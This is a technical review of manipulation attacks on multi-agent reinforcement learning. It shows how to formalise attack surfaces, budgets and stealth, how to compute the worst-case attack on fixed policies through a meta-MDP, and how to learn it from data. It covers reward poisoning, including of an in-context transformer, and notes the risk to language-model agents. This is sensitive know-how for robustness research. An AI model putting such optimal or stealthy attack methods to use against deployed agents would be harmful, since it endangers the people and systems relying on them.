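# Manipulation attacks in multi-agent reinforcement learning: computing the worst attack and a robust defence

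## Background: Markov games, equilibria and computational difficulty

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a program or a robot learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as driverless cars at a junction or robots in a warehouse, act in one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The agents rely on the readings they receive of the state of the world and, while they learn, on reports of the rewards they have earned. A manipulation attack falsifies some of this information to change what the agents do. For example, Wu (2024), in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, describes an attacker who misinforms economic agents about the state of the economy so that they make irrational investments.

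### One agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward for each move, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy π gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards counting for less:

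V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s]

Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives a small example in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. A robot in a corridor of three cells, left, middle and right, earns 1 for entering the right cell, which ends the task. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the robot stays where it is. With γ = 0.9, the value of the middle cell under the policy "always move right" satisfies V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V ≈ 0.976. The left cell, one step further away, is worth about 0.857. Equations like this one, which express a state's value in terms of the values of its successors, are called Bellman equations. Most algorithms in this field solve them in some form.

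An MDP always has an optimal policy. It need not randomise, and it is the best policy from every state at once.

Often the agent cannot see the state, only an observation that depends on it. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and a good policy has to use the history of observations. The agent can compress that history into a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. In Garrido-Merchán's example, a sensor reports which of two rooms holds an object and is right 85% of the time. If the rooms are equally likely at first, one reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. This calculation assumes that the sensor's errors follow a known distribution, which fails when an attacker chooses the errors.

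### Several agents

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, extends the MDP to several players; Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) uses a definition in which each player i has its own action set and reward function r_i(s, **a**), where **a** = (a₁, …, a_n) is the joint action, the list of all players' actions at that step. The joint action also determines the probabilities of the next state. If players see only observations, the game is partially observable, as with a single agent.

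Some papers replace the discount factor by a finite horizon of H steps. Values then follow by working backwards from the last step. The value to player i of joint action **a** at step h, if everyone follows policy π afterwards, is

Q_{i,h}(s, **a**) = R_{i,h}(s, **a**) + Σ P_h(s′ | s, **a**) V_{i,h+1}(s′)

and at step H only the immediate reward is left. This procedure is backward induction.

Two special cases are important for computation. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and turn-based if only one player moves in each state.

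Two robots now share a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. Robot A starts at the west end and robot B at the east end, and each has to reach the opposite end. At every step, each robot either goes or waits. A robot that goes alone crosses and earns 10. If both go, they collide, lose 10 each and return to their starting ends. Again γ = 0.9, and there is no slipping. The state records which robots have yet to cross, and the table gives the totals for A and B, in that order, from the first step.

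| | B goes | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes | −10, −10, then both try again | 10, 9 |
| A waits | 9, 10 | 0, 0, then both try again |

The robot that crosses second earns its 10 one step later, which is worth 9 at the start.

### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a policy that maximises a player's value while the other players' policies stay fixed. If B always waits, A's best response is to go. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that finding a best response is a single-agent problem. If the other players follow fixed policies that depend only on the current state, they are in effect part of the environment, and the remaining player faces an MDP.

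In a Nash equilibrium every player's policy is a best response to the others'. "A goes, B waits" is one, since A would lose a step by waiting and B would cause a collision by going.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium from every state, including states that play never reaches. Suppose A crosses first, but its policy also rules out crossing after B. When play begins in the start state, this rule never applies because B never crosses first, so the two policies still form a Nash equilibrium. They are not Markov perfect, because in the state where only A has yet to cross, A forgoes 10 by not crossing.

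A dominant strategy equilibrium has the stricter requirement that each player's action be best for it whatever the others do. Wu gives a two-player example in which action 1 earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the other player picks action 1, and 1 instead of 0 if the other picks action 2, so neither player needs to predict the other's choice. The corridor has no such equilibrium, because a robot should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes.

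In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal recommends a joint action, and no player gains by deciding to ignore the signal before seeing it. For example, a coin toss can determine whether A or B goes first, which gives each robot 9.5 on average.

Finally, one player may commit to a policy before the others choose, which is the Stackelberg setting. If A can bind itself to going, and B knows this, B waits and A collects its 10. Security problems have this shape, since a defender deploys a policy and an attacker can then study it. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define the victim's problem as

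max over π of min over ν ∈ BR(π) of V₁(π, ν)

where π is the victim's policy, BR(π) is the set of the attacker's best responses to it, and V₁ is the victim's value. The inner minimum covers ties: if two attacks serve the attacker equally well, the victim reckons with the one that hurts it more. The solution is a weak Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Why an attacker on learners has a harder target

Robot A's optimal policy is defined only once B's policy is specified. The corridor has three Markov perfect equilibria in which the policies ignore the step count. In two of them, one robot gets 10 and the other gets 9, and these two equilibria differ only in which robot gets 10. In the third, each robot goes with probability about 0.23 at each step until one of them gets across, and each robot's expected payoff is only about 6.8.

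An attacker who steers a single learner by altering its rewards only has to make the target policy the best one, since a competent learner will then find it. With several learners, making the target an equilibrium may achieve nothing, because they may settle on a different equilibrium. Wu concludes that the attacker should make the target the *unique* equilibrium, and adds that the learners must be able to find it with the computation and communication they have.

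Suppose the attacker wants B to go first every time. This is already an equilibrium of the corridor, but so is A going first every time. The attacker can rule out the second equilibrium by telling B that the reward for a collision is +1 instead of −10. B can then guarantee itself 10 by always going. If A waits, B earns 10 at once. If A goes, B earns 1 now and can expect 10 from the next step, which is worth 9 after discounting. Waiting brings B at most 9, so B goes, and A's only best response is to wait.

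The attacker has to change a second number to make waiting dominant for A too, meaning that it is better whichever action B takes, provided later play follows the target. Cutting A's reported reward for crossing first from 10 to 8 is enough, because waiting a step and then crossing second is worth 8.1. Once the robots comply, they receive neither false reward, because the events that trigger those rewards don't happen. Several of the known attacks on learners that need the least tampering work this way, by falsifying the rewards for actions that the victims soon stop taking.

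None of this applies when the victims' policies are already fixed. The attacker then needs only a best response to those policies, not an equilibrium. Finding that best response reduces to a single-agent problem, the meta-MDP.

### Planning, learning and the time of the attack

Planning means computing a policy from a known model, which takes computing time. Learning means finding a policy without the model, which mainly requires data. The attacker and the defender can each face either problem. For example, an attacker who knows the environment and the victim's policy can plan an attack, while one who doesn't know them can try attacks and learn from the results.

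Online learners gather data by acting, while offline learners receive a fixed dataset of past play. A common assumption about online learners is that they have "no regret". A player's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight, with the other players' moves unchanged. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round goes to zero. For the standard algorithm EXP3.P, regret grows roughly as √T. The no-regret assumption is fairly mild. It guarantees that the learners' average play approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but only a coarse correlated equilibrium in general games.

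Attacks also differ in their timing. A test-time attack feeds false information to a trained policy. A training-time attack, or poisoning, corrupts what the agents learn from, and the damage stays in the policy after the attack ends. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction. Robustness against one kind of attack is little evidence of robustness against the other.

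### What counts as computable

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. Theorists treat a problem as tractable if such an algorithm solves it. For Markov games the input can be enormous, because it lists a reward and transition probabilities for every joint action. With five actions per agent, Garrido-Merchán counts 25 joint actions for two agents, 3,125 for five and 9,765,625 for ten. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game can therefore still be too slow for a large team.

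The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time. NP contains those whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* Most theorists expect the classes to differ. If they do, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

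That is a statement about worst cases, and it leaves open how slow the best algorithm must be. Researchers used to address that question by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch report in their blog *Computational Complexity*. So when a paper proves a defence problem NP-hard, the result rules out only a fast general method, assuming P ≠ NP.

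Computing equilibria involves another class, PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution, by a parity argument, though it may be hard to find. Theorists believe that the hardest problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm. Solving an MDP takes polynomial time, and so does finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with a single round. Without the zero-sum condition, the single-round problem is already PPAD-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) extends this result to approximate Markov perfect equilibria.

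Letting players correlate their actions makes equilibria tractable in single-round games, but not always in Markov games. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that even approximate coarse correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute in two-player, turn-based games if the policies must satisfy the equilibrium condition in every state and may not depend on the step count. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that this hardness remains when only one player controls the transitions and each player has two actions. If policies may change from step to step, backward induction computes an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

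These results give attackers a reason to install a dominant strategy equilibrium, which learners can find without solving a hard problem. A useful exception for defenders is the zero-sum, turn-based game with a visible state, for which McMahan and colleagues can compute a defence in polynomial time.

### A short history

Research on these attacks began with images. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) altered the screen images given to neural networks trained to play four Atari games. Changes of at most 0.001 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the score by half or more. Early attacks mostly aimed at immediate damage. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) characterised the false observations that do a fixed policy the most harm over time. *Robust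 Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), by much the same group, trained neural networks to produce them. Work on altered rewards had concentrated on single learners. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) extended it to several no-regret learners at once, and *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) extended it to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (2023) then treated zero-sum games, where creating a unique Nash equilibrium is enough for the attacker. In the same year, McMahan and colleagues combined attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards in a single model.

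## Stating what the attacker can change

Computing a worst attack or a defence first requires stating which information the attacker can alter, within what limits and for what purpose. McMahan and colleagues do this by identifying four points in each time step, called attack surfaces, where information passes between the victim and the environment.

### One time step

In the list below, a dagger marks a value the attacker has substituted for the real one. The examples come from the corridor where robots A and B cannot pass each other.

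1. The environment enters a state s. The attacker can change it to s†, for instance by carrying a robot that has already crossed back to its starting end. The observation, the reward and the next state then all depend on s†.
2. The victim receives an observation o. The attacker can replace it with o†, for instance by making A's sensor report that B has already crossed. The state stays as it was, but the victim now chooses its action from π(o†).
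3. The victim sends an action a to the environment. The attacker can replace it with a†, turning "wait" into "go". The reward and the next state depend on a†.
4. The environment produces a reward r. The attacker can report r† instead. The next state still follows from the state and the action, so the false reward affects only the victim's information.

If the victim normally sees the whole state, an observation attack shows it a false state, which the literature calls a perceived-state attack.

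The same notation covers a team if o lists every agent's observation and a is the joint action. McMahan and colleagues point out that attacking many victims then looks like attacking one victim with a very large action set. An opponent who lies about its own goals needs a different model, because that opponent is one of the players.

### Feasible sets

An attacker can rarely substitute anything it likes. Some changes are physically impossible, and others would expose it. For each surface, the model therefore includes a feasible set, which contains the values the attacker can put in place:

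- B(s), a set of states
- B(s, o), a set of observations
- B(s, o, a), a set of actions
- B(s, o, a, r), a set of rewards

The later sets have more arguments because feasibility can depend on what has already happened in the step, including the attacker's own earlier changes. For example, a robot that waited cannot have collided, so reporting a collision would reveal the attacker. B(s, o, a, r) should exclude that report whenever a is "wait". If a set contains only the true value, as in B(s, o, a) = {a}, the attacker cannot use that surface.

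Many practical limits fit this form directly. For sensor readings, the usual choice is a bound on the size of the change:

B(s, o) = {o† : ‖o† − o‖ ≤ ε}

McMahan and colleagues use a grid world in which most cells are under surveillance. In those cells the sets contain only the true value, but in two unmonitored corners the attacker can choose any value. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the attacker shift the observations of compromised agents by a bounded amount, but not change those of other agents. If only robot A is compromised, B(s, o) contains the pairs in which robot A's reading is shifted by at most ε and robot B's reading is correct.

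### Budgets

*Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes limits on the magnitude of each change from limits on volume, the amount of data the attacker can change. A feasible set handles magnitude. It cannot handle volume on its own, because whether the attacker may act now depends on how often it has acted before. The remedy is to add a counter k to the state, giving the number of alterations the attacker has left. For observations this gives

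B((s, k), o) = B(s, o) if k ≥ 1, and {o} if k = 0

and k falls by one whenever o† differs from o. A limit of K alterations multiplies the number of states by K + 1, which is usually affordable.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) uses such a counter for a planner whose model of the world may be wrong at a limited number of steps, and solves the problem by backward induction. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses one for attacks on teams in the video game StarCraft II. The counter falls by one at each step where the attacker overrides the team's joint action. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023), the amount of budget an attack uses depends on which attacker targets which agent, and attackers can save unused budget for later. The state then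 has to record the remaining budgets instead of a count.

The attacker always knows the counter, but a victim can keep count only if it sees the attacks. Mannor and colleagues study a planner that can keep count because it sees each deviation after it happens. They also show that the timing of the choices matters, because finding a good policy is NP-hard in general if the deviating states are fixed in advance and the planner cannot see them.

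A budget can greatly change the result. In the corridor of three cells, the single robot's value from the left cell is about 0.857. If the attacker can turn "right" into "stay", each substitution delays the robot by one step, which multiplies its value by 0.9. With a budget of three substitutions, the attacker can lower the value to about 0.62. Without a limit, it can keep the robot in place forever and lower the value to 0.

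Some attack budgets are soft limits. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) subtracts a penalty from the attacker's objective when the attacker exceeds its budget, so the attacker can exceed it if the gain outweighs the penalty.

### Stealth over time

Bounding each change is a crude way to keep an attack stealthy, because the victim may also notice a suspicious pattern over many steps. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) instead limits how much the attack changes the distribution of everything the victim sees and does. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions with and without the attack are identical.

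The paper's small example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The victim sees the state and picks one of two actions, and without an attack its expected reward is 1. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the victim can detect the attack because it then sees the rarer state two-thirds of the time. An undetectable attacker always lies in the rarer state and lies half the time in the other. The victim then sees each state as often as it should, but its expected reward falls to 1/6.

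Feasible sets for single steps cannot express this rule, because each lie is acceptable on its own and the rule limits how often the attacker tells it. If the victim tests its whole history for tampering, the attacker's state must also include that history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. A realistic stealth requirement can therefore weaken the best attack but also make it much harder to compute.

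Calling an attack "stealthy" means little unless the evaluator names the detector it is supposed to evade. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, an attack is stealthy if it preserves the team's reward while raising the team's safety costs. A test on observation frequencies could still detect such an attack.

### The attacker's goal

The attacker has its own reward function g(s, a, r). It looks for an attack policy ν that maximises

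E[g(s₀, a₀, r₀) + γg(s₁, a₁, r₁) + γ²g(s₂, a₂, r₂) + …]

McMahan and colleagues give two main examples of g. An attacker who wants to minimise the victim's reward has g(s, a, r) = −r. An attacker who wants to enforce a target policy π† has g(s, a, r) = 1 if a = π†(s), and 0 otherwise. In the two-robot corridor, the target at the start might be "A waits, B goes".

g is computed from the values after any alteration, so under the second goal an attacker who controls the action surface can score 1 at a step by overwriting the victims' actions, even if no victim chose the target. An evaluator who wants to know whether false information can mislead the agents should switch that surface off. With a team, partial success also earns no credit under the formula, so if the attacker only needs A to wait, g should depend on A's action alone.

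### Specification errors

A false reward cannot change the behaviour of a fixed policy that ignores past rewards. Such a policy draws its action from π(o), and the next state depends only on s and a, so r† cannot affect anything that happens later. Unchanged behaviour under a reward attack is therefore not evidence that such a policy is robust.

False rewards matter when the victim uses rewards to choose its actions. Learners do, which is why reward poisoning works during training. Policies with memory can also use rewards this way after training has ended. In McMahan and colleagues' version for such victims, the false reward r† enters the memory, which affects the next action.

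An example in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows why it matters what the attacker can change. A policy chooses between two actions at every step. One always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the policy's designer doesn't know which. A policy that can't observe its rewards does best by choosing at random each time, which has a value of 5 if γ = 0.9. A policy that can observe them chooses at random once, then sticks with whichever action the first reward shows is better, which has a value of 9.5. If an attacker falsifies just that first reward, the second policy chooses the wrong action at every later step and its value drops to 0.5, while the random policy's value is still 5.

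Sasnauskas and colleagues found a similar weakness in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Their transformer adapts to a new task by reading a record of its recent actions and rewards, without changing its weights. When it had to choose among five options 500 times, its regret rose from 11.5 with unaltered rewards to 59.4 when a trained attacker falsified the rewards in about 40% of steps. The researchers argue that agents built on language models face the same risk, because outside tools can contaminate the text those agents work from.

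Another error is to confuse damage in reported rewards with damage in true rewards. McMahan and colleagues measure the victim's value in reported rewards. Under g = −r, an attacker who can alter the rewards of a fixed, memoryless policy will then report the lowest feasible number at every step. If robot A crosses safely and earns 10, but the attacker reports −10, the reported reward falls by 20 while the true reward is unchanged. Reported rewards can also hide real damage. For example, a false reward of +1 for each collision improves the robots' recorded performance while they crash. Reported reward is the right measure if the attacker can actually take it away, such as by intercepting a payment. Otherwise the evaluator should use true rewards, as Sasnauskas and colleagues do.

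Feasible sets that are too small or too large give misleading results. If they are too small, a defence looks safer than it is. Much of the work on agents that see images assumes that the attacker can change each image only within a small norm bound. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes realistic false images that exceed this bound and sharply reduce the victim's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues also find that hardening a policy can work against small changes but fail against large ones. They add that an attacker can make large changes in the real world, for example by placing patches where a camera will see them.

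If the sets are too large, every policy scores badly and the analysis cannot separate good policies from bad ones. The attacker who can hold the robot in place for ever reduces a good policy to a value of 0, the same as a policy that never moves. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) makes a related criticism of models that allow the worst case in every state at once, and uses a budget to correct the problem. The problem also affects training. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong make the task unsolvable, while attacks that are too weak produce no real robustness. McMahan and colleagues concede that even an optimal defence may be useless against a very powerful attacker, and they advise improving detection, which shrinks the feasible sets.

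The size of an attacker's budget has to come from what the defender can detect or physically prevent. For accidental faults, Mannor and colleagues derive a limit from the fault rate. If each of 100 steps goes wrong independently with probability 0.02, their formula gives at most six faults with 95% probability. This calculation does not apply to an attacker, who chooses when to act. Because the right budget is usually uncertain, computing the victim's value for several budgets is safer than relying on one.

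### What an evaluator should record

Evaluations that agree on all of this can still differ in what the attacker knows. McMahan and colleagues' attacker sees the state, observation, action and reward as they arise. The attacker in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* knows the global state and the victims' algorithms. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes much less. Its attacker knows how many agents there are and the size and range of their observations, but not their actions, rewards, policies or training environment. In one version, the attacker can read the observations before altering them, for example by intercepting network traffic. In the other, it alters them blindly, for example by broadcasting false GPS signals. Robustness against the blind attacker is weak evidence of robustness against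 an attacker who has studied the policy.

The table lists the choices to record, with a sample specification for the two-robot corridor.

| Choice | Sample entry |
| --- | --- |
| Attack surfaces | Observations only |
| Feasible sets | The attacker can reverse a robot's reading of whether the other has crossed, at most twice per run |
| Attacker's knowledge | Both robots' policies, and the true state at every step |
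| Attacker's goal | Minimise the two robots' combined true reward |
| Compromised agents | A only |
| Are the victims still learning? | No, both policies are fixed and have no memory |

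## Computing the worst attack on a fixed policy

A team with a fixed policy is in effect part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker faces a single-agent problem, which McMahan and colleagues call the meta-MDP. Its states record what the victims and the environment have exchanged so far in the current time step, and its actions are the feasible alterations.

### The meta-MDP

Each time step of the game becomes four sub-steps, one for each attack surface. In the table, O(s) is the distribution of observations in state s, and R(s, a) is the distribution of rewards after action a.

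| Meta-state | The attacker chooses | Response | Next meta-state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | s† from B(s) | The environment draws o from O(s†) | (s†, o) |
| (s, o) | o† from B(s, o) | The victims draw a from π(o†) | (s, o†, a) |
| (s, o, a) | a† from B(s, o, a) | The environment draws r from R(s, a†) | (s, o, a†, r) |
| (s, o, a, r) | r† from B(s, o, a, r) | The environment draws s′ from P(s, a) | s′ |

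An altered value overwrites the original, so the s in the second row is the state after the attacker has acted on it. A surface that the attacker cannot use still has a sub-step, but the attacker has only one option there. The initial state s has the same distribution as in the original game.

The attacker earns nothing in the first three sub-steps. In the fourth it earns g(s, a, r†), its reward function from the previous section.

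The attacker receives a reward only once every four sub-steps, so the meta-MDP uses a discount factor of γ^(1/4), which multiplies later rewards by γ over four sub-steps. For γ = 0.9, the meta-MDP's discount factor is about 0.974. With a finite horizon and no discounting, H time steps become 4H sub-steps.

According to Proposition 1 in the paper, an optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack, and the two have the same value. The first claim holds because a rule for choosing alterations produces the same events with the same probabilities in the meta-MDP as in the real interaction, so the rule with the highest expected return in one also has the highest in the other. The second claim needs a small correction because the first reward arrives three sub-steps after the start, which makes every value in the meta-MDP γ^(3/4) times the attacker's true value. This factor is the same for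 all attacks and cannot change their ranking, but an evaluator who wants to measure the damage has to divide the meta-MDP value by it.

Every MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so the attacker doesn't have to randomise or remember earlier time steps. It needs to store s, o, a and r only for the current time step.

### A two-step example

Suppose a team of warehouse robots runs for two time steps, without discounting, and an attacker who can alter only their observations tries to minimise the team's total reward. The robots start in an aisle. If they receive a true observation there, they earn a joint reward of 2 and move to the edge of a loading platform. If they receive a false one, they earn 0 and go to a depot. At the edge, a true observation leads to a reward of 1, but a false one makes a robot drive off the platform, and the team receives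 −10. At the depot, the team earns 2 and the attacker cannot falsify anything.

This attacker has a choice only in the second sub-step, so one decision per time step is enough. Backward induction starts with the places the team can be at the last step.

| Place | Team's total from here if the observation is true | If it is false | Attacker's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depot | 2 | not feasible | none |
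| Edge | 1 | −10 | false |
| Aisle | 2 + (−10) = −8 | 0 + 2 = 2 | true |

The optimal attacker tells the truth in the aisle and lies at the edge, which reduces the team's total to −8. Without an attack, the team earns 2 + 1 = 3.

A greedy attacker, who considers only the next reward, gives a false observation in the aisle because that makes the next reward 0 instead of 2. The robots then collect 2 at the depot, so the attack reduces their total by only 1. Even an attacker who tosses a coin at each opportunity does more damage, bringing the robots' average total to −0.25, because it sometimes lets them reach the edge. A robustness test that used only the greedy attack would put the damage at 1 when it can be as high as 11. Limiting the attacker to a single false observation wouldn't help the team, since the optimal attack uses only one.

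The same calculation works for a game that never ends. Zhang and colleagues gave the equation for false states in 2020:

V(s) = min over s† ∈ B(s) of Σ_a π(a | s†) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The problem has no last step to work backward from, so the attacker starts with any guess for V and applies the right-hand side to it repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error to less than a hundredth of its initial size.

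McMahan and colleagues give a similar shortcut for all four surfaces, in which the attacker makes one decision per time step. It requires a visible state, deterministic rewards and a deterministic policy without memory. It also allows only one alteration per time step, so the full meta-MDP is needed to compute the worst attack when the attacker can falsify an observation and then overwrite the resulting action.

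### How large the problem is

The number of meta-states is at most

|S| + |S||O| + |S||O||A| + |S||O||A||R|

where |S|, |O|, |A| and |R| are the numbers of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. (The paper prints only the last term as its bound, which can be too low by a factor of up to four.) The attacker never has more than |S| + |O| + |A| + |R| alterations to choose from.

The corridor with two robots has four states, depending on which robots have yet to cross. If each robot receives a reading that names one of these states, there are 16 joint observations, along with four joint actions and three possible values of the combined reward (−20, 0 and 10). The meta-MDP then has at most 4 + 64 + 256 + 768 = 1,092 meta-states, which is small enough for a laptop to solve immediately.

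The attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time (Proposition 2), because the meta-MDP's size is polynomial in the size of the game's description and planning in an MDP takes polynomial time. This result requires rewards to take finitely many values, because the last kind of meta-state includes the reward and there would otherwise be infinitely many such states. If the attacker cannot alter rewards, the meta-state need not include them, so the condition is unnecessary.

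Defenders can also use the value of the optimal attack with g = −r to find how low the victims' expected reward can fall under any attack in the feasible sets. McMahan and colleagues note that their method can therefore also certify a given policy's robustness. Finding that a greedy or trained attack does little damage doesn't certify robustness, since a more damaging attack may exist.

### Learning the attack

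To build the meta-MDP, the attacker needs the environment's probabilities and the victims' policy. An attacker who knows neither can still act in the meta-MDP, because the real victims and the real environment produce all its responses. At each sub-step the attacker sees the new value, chooses an alteration and waits for the next value. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from the results which alterations to choose.

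The warehouse example has only three possible runs: a lie in the aisle, which earns the team 2; two true observations, which earn it 3; and a true observation followed by a lie, which earns it −8. An attacker who chooses at random soon sees all three and so learns the optimal attack. If rewards or movements are random, the attacker has to repeat each choice often enough to estimate its average result.

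For the amount of data, McMahan and colleagues rely on a result about ordinary MDPs. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, show that a learner can find a policy within ε of the optimum from roughly

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

sampled transitions, ignoring logarithmic factors, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In the meta-MDP, |S| and |A| count meta-states and alterations, and γ^(1/4) replaces γ. For γ = 0.9 the change of discount alone makes the bound about 57 times larger.

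This bound assumes a simulator that the learner can start in any state with any action. An attacker with a copy of the victims' software may have such a simulator, but an attacker on a live system can only act from the states that arise. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fits the live case better. It studies a learner that plays repeated episodes of H steps and needs roughly |S||A|H⁴/ε² transitions. The meta-MDP has four times as many steps per episode, so 4H replaces H in that expression.

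Both figures are polynomial, but they assume that the victims keep the same policy throughout. If the operator retrains or withdraws the team after its first few accidents, the attacker may never collect enough data. Exploration also does visible damage before the attacker has learned much. An attacker who computes the attack from a stolen policy avoids both problems, so keeping the policy secret gives some protection but does not guarantee safety.

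The attacker also needs to see the true state. If it sees only part of it, it faces a POMDP instead of an MDP, and neither proposition applies. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal memoryless policy for every POMDP. An attack learned from partial information can be harmful but still far from the worst.

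### Environments too large for tables

Many environments have far too many states to list. One remedy is to describe each state and action by a short vector of features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study linear MDPs, in which

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ and r(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ⟩

Here φ(s, a) is a vector of d features that the learner knows, while μ and θ are unknown. The brackets denote the dot product. Any finite MDP fits this form with one feature per state-action pair, so the form only helps when d is much smaller than the number of pairs. The regret of Jin and colleagues' algorithm over T steps grows roughly as √(d³H³T), regardless of the number of states.

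McMahan and colleagues extend their attack to this setting in Theorem 1. They state that if the environment and the victims' policy are both linear, the meta-MDP is also linear and has at most one more feature than whichever of the two has more features. The extra feature holds the attacker's reward.

The argument depends on the separate sub-steps. Each one involves a single source of chance: the observation, the victims' choice, the reward or the next state. If each of these is linear, the transition in each sub-step is linear as well. Zhang and colleagues' formulation of 2020 covers the whole time step with one transition:

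P̃(s′ | s, s†) = Σ_a π(a | s†) P(s′ | s, a)

This calculation multiplies the policy by the environment's transition probabilities. When both are written in linear form, their unknowns are multiplied together, so McMahan and colleagues conclude that the transition is quadratic.

However, their proof has a gap. Jin and colleagues' definition requires the linear formula to give the right probability for every next state, including zero for those that cannot follow. The proof shows this only for the meta-states that can follow. Suppose the attacker shows the victims o† in state s. The next meta-state must still contain s, but the proof's vectors give a meta-state the same positive probability whichever state it contains.

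Adding a few features cannot fix this. In an environment with 1,000 states that the attacker cannot change, each meta-state s leads only to pairs (s, o) with the same s, so no two of these 1,000 meta-states share a successor. A linear formula needs at least 1,000 features to produce 1,000 distributions that don't overlap, even if the original environment needs only five. As it stands, Theorem 1 therefore does not show that attacks on large linear environments can be computed efficiently.

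For some attackers the conclusion can be rescued, and one route runs through the older formulation. An attacker who knows π can average the features over the victims' actions:

φ̃(s, s†) = Σ_a π(a | s†) φ(s, a)

Then P̃(s′ | s, s†) = ⟨φ̃(s, s†), μ(s′)⟩ for every s′, with no more features than the original environment. An attacker who falsifies only observations and wants to minimise the victims' reward can use Jin and colleagues' algorithm directly.

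An attacker who alters only actions doesn't need to know π. If the victims see the state, the attacker makes its decisions at pairs (s, a), and after it substitutes a† for a, the next pair is (s′, a′) with probability P(s′ | s, a†)π(a′ | s′). The attacker's choice affects this probability only through φ(s, a†), so the attacker's problem is linear here too. The case of an attacker who combines several surfaces requires a different argument.

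Jin and colleagues' algorithm compares all available actions at every step, so its running time grows with the number of alterations the attacker can make as well as the number of features.

### Victims with memory

So far the victims have chosen their actions from the current observation alone. If they also use a finite memory m, the attacker adds m to every meta-state. The victims then draw their action from π(m, o†) in the second sub-step.

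The attacker also has to track how the victims' memory changes. In McMahan and colleagues' version, the victims store the false observation o†, the action a they chose, and the false reward r†. They don't store a† because they don't know the attacker replaced their action with it. The attacker may therefore accept a smaller payoff at one step to leave the victims with a memory that helps the attack at the next.

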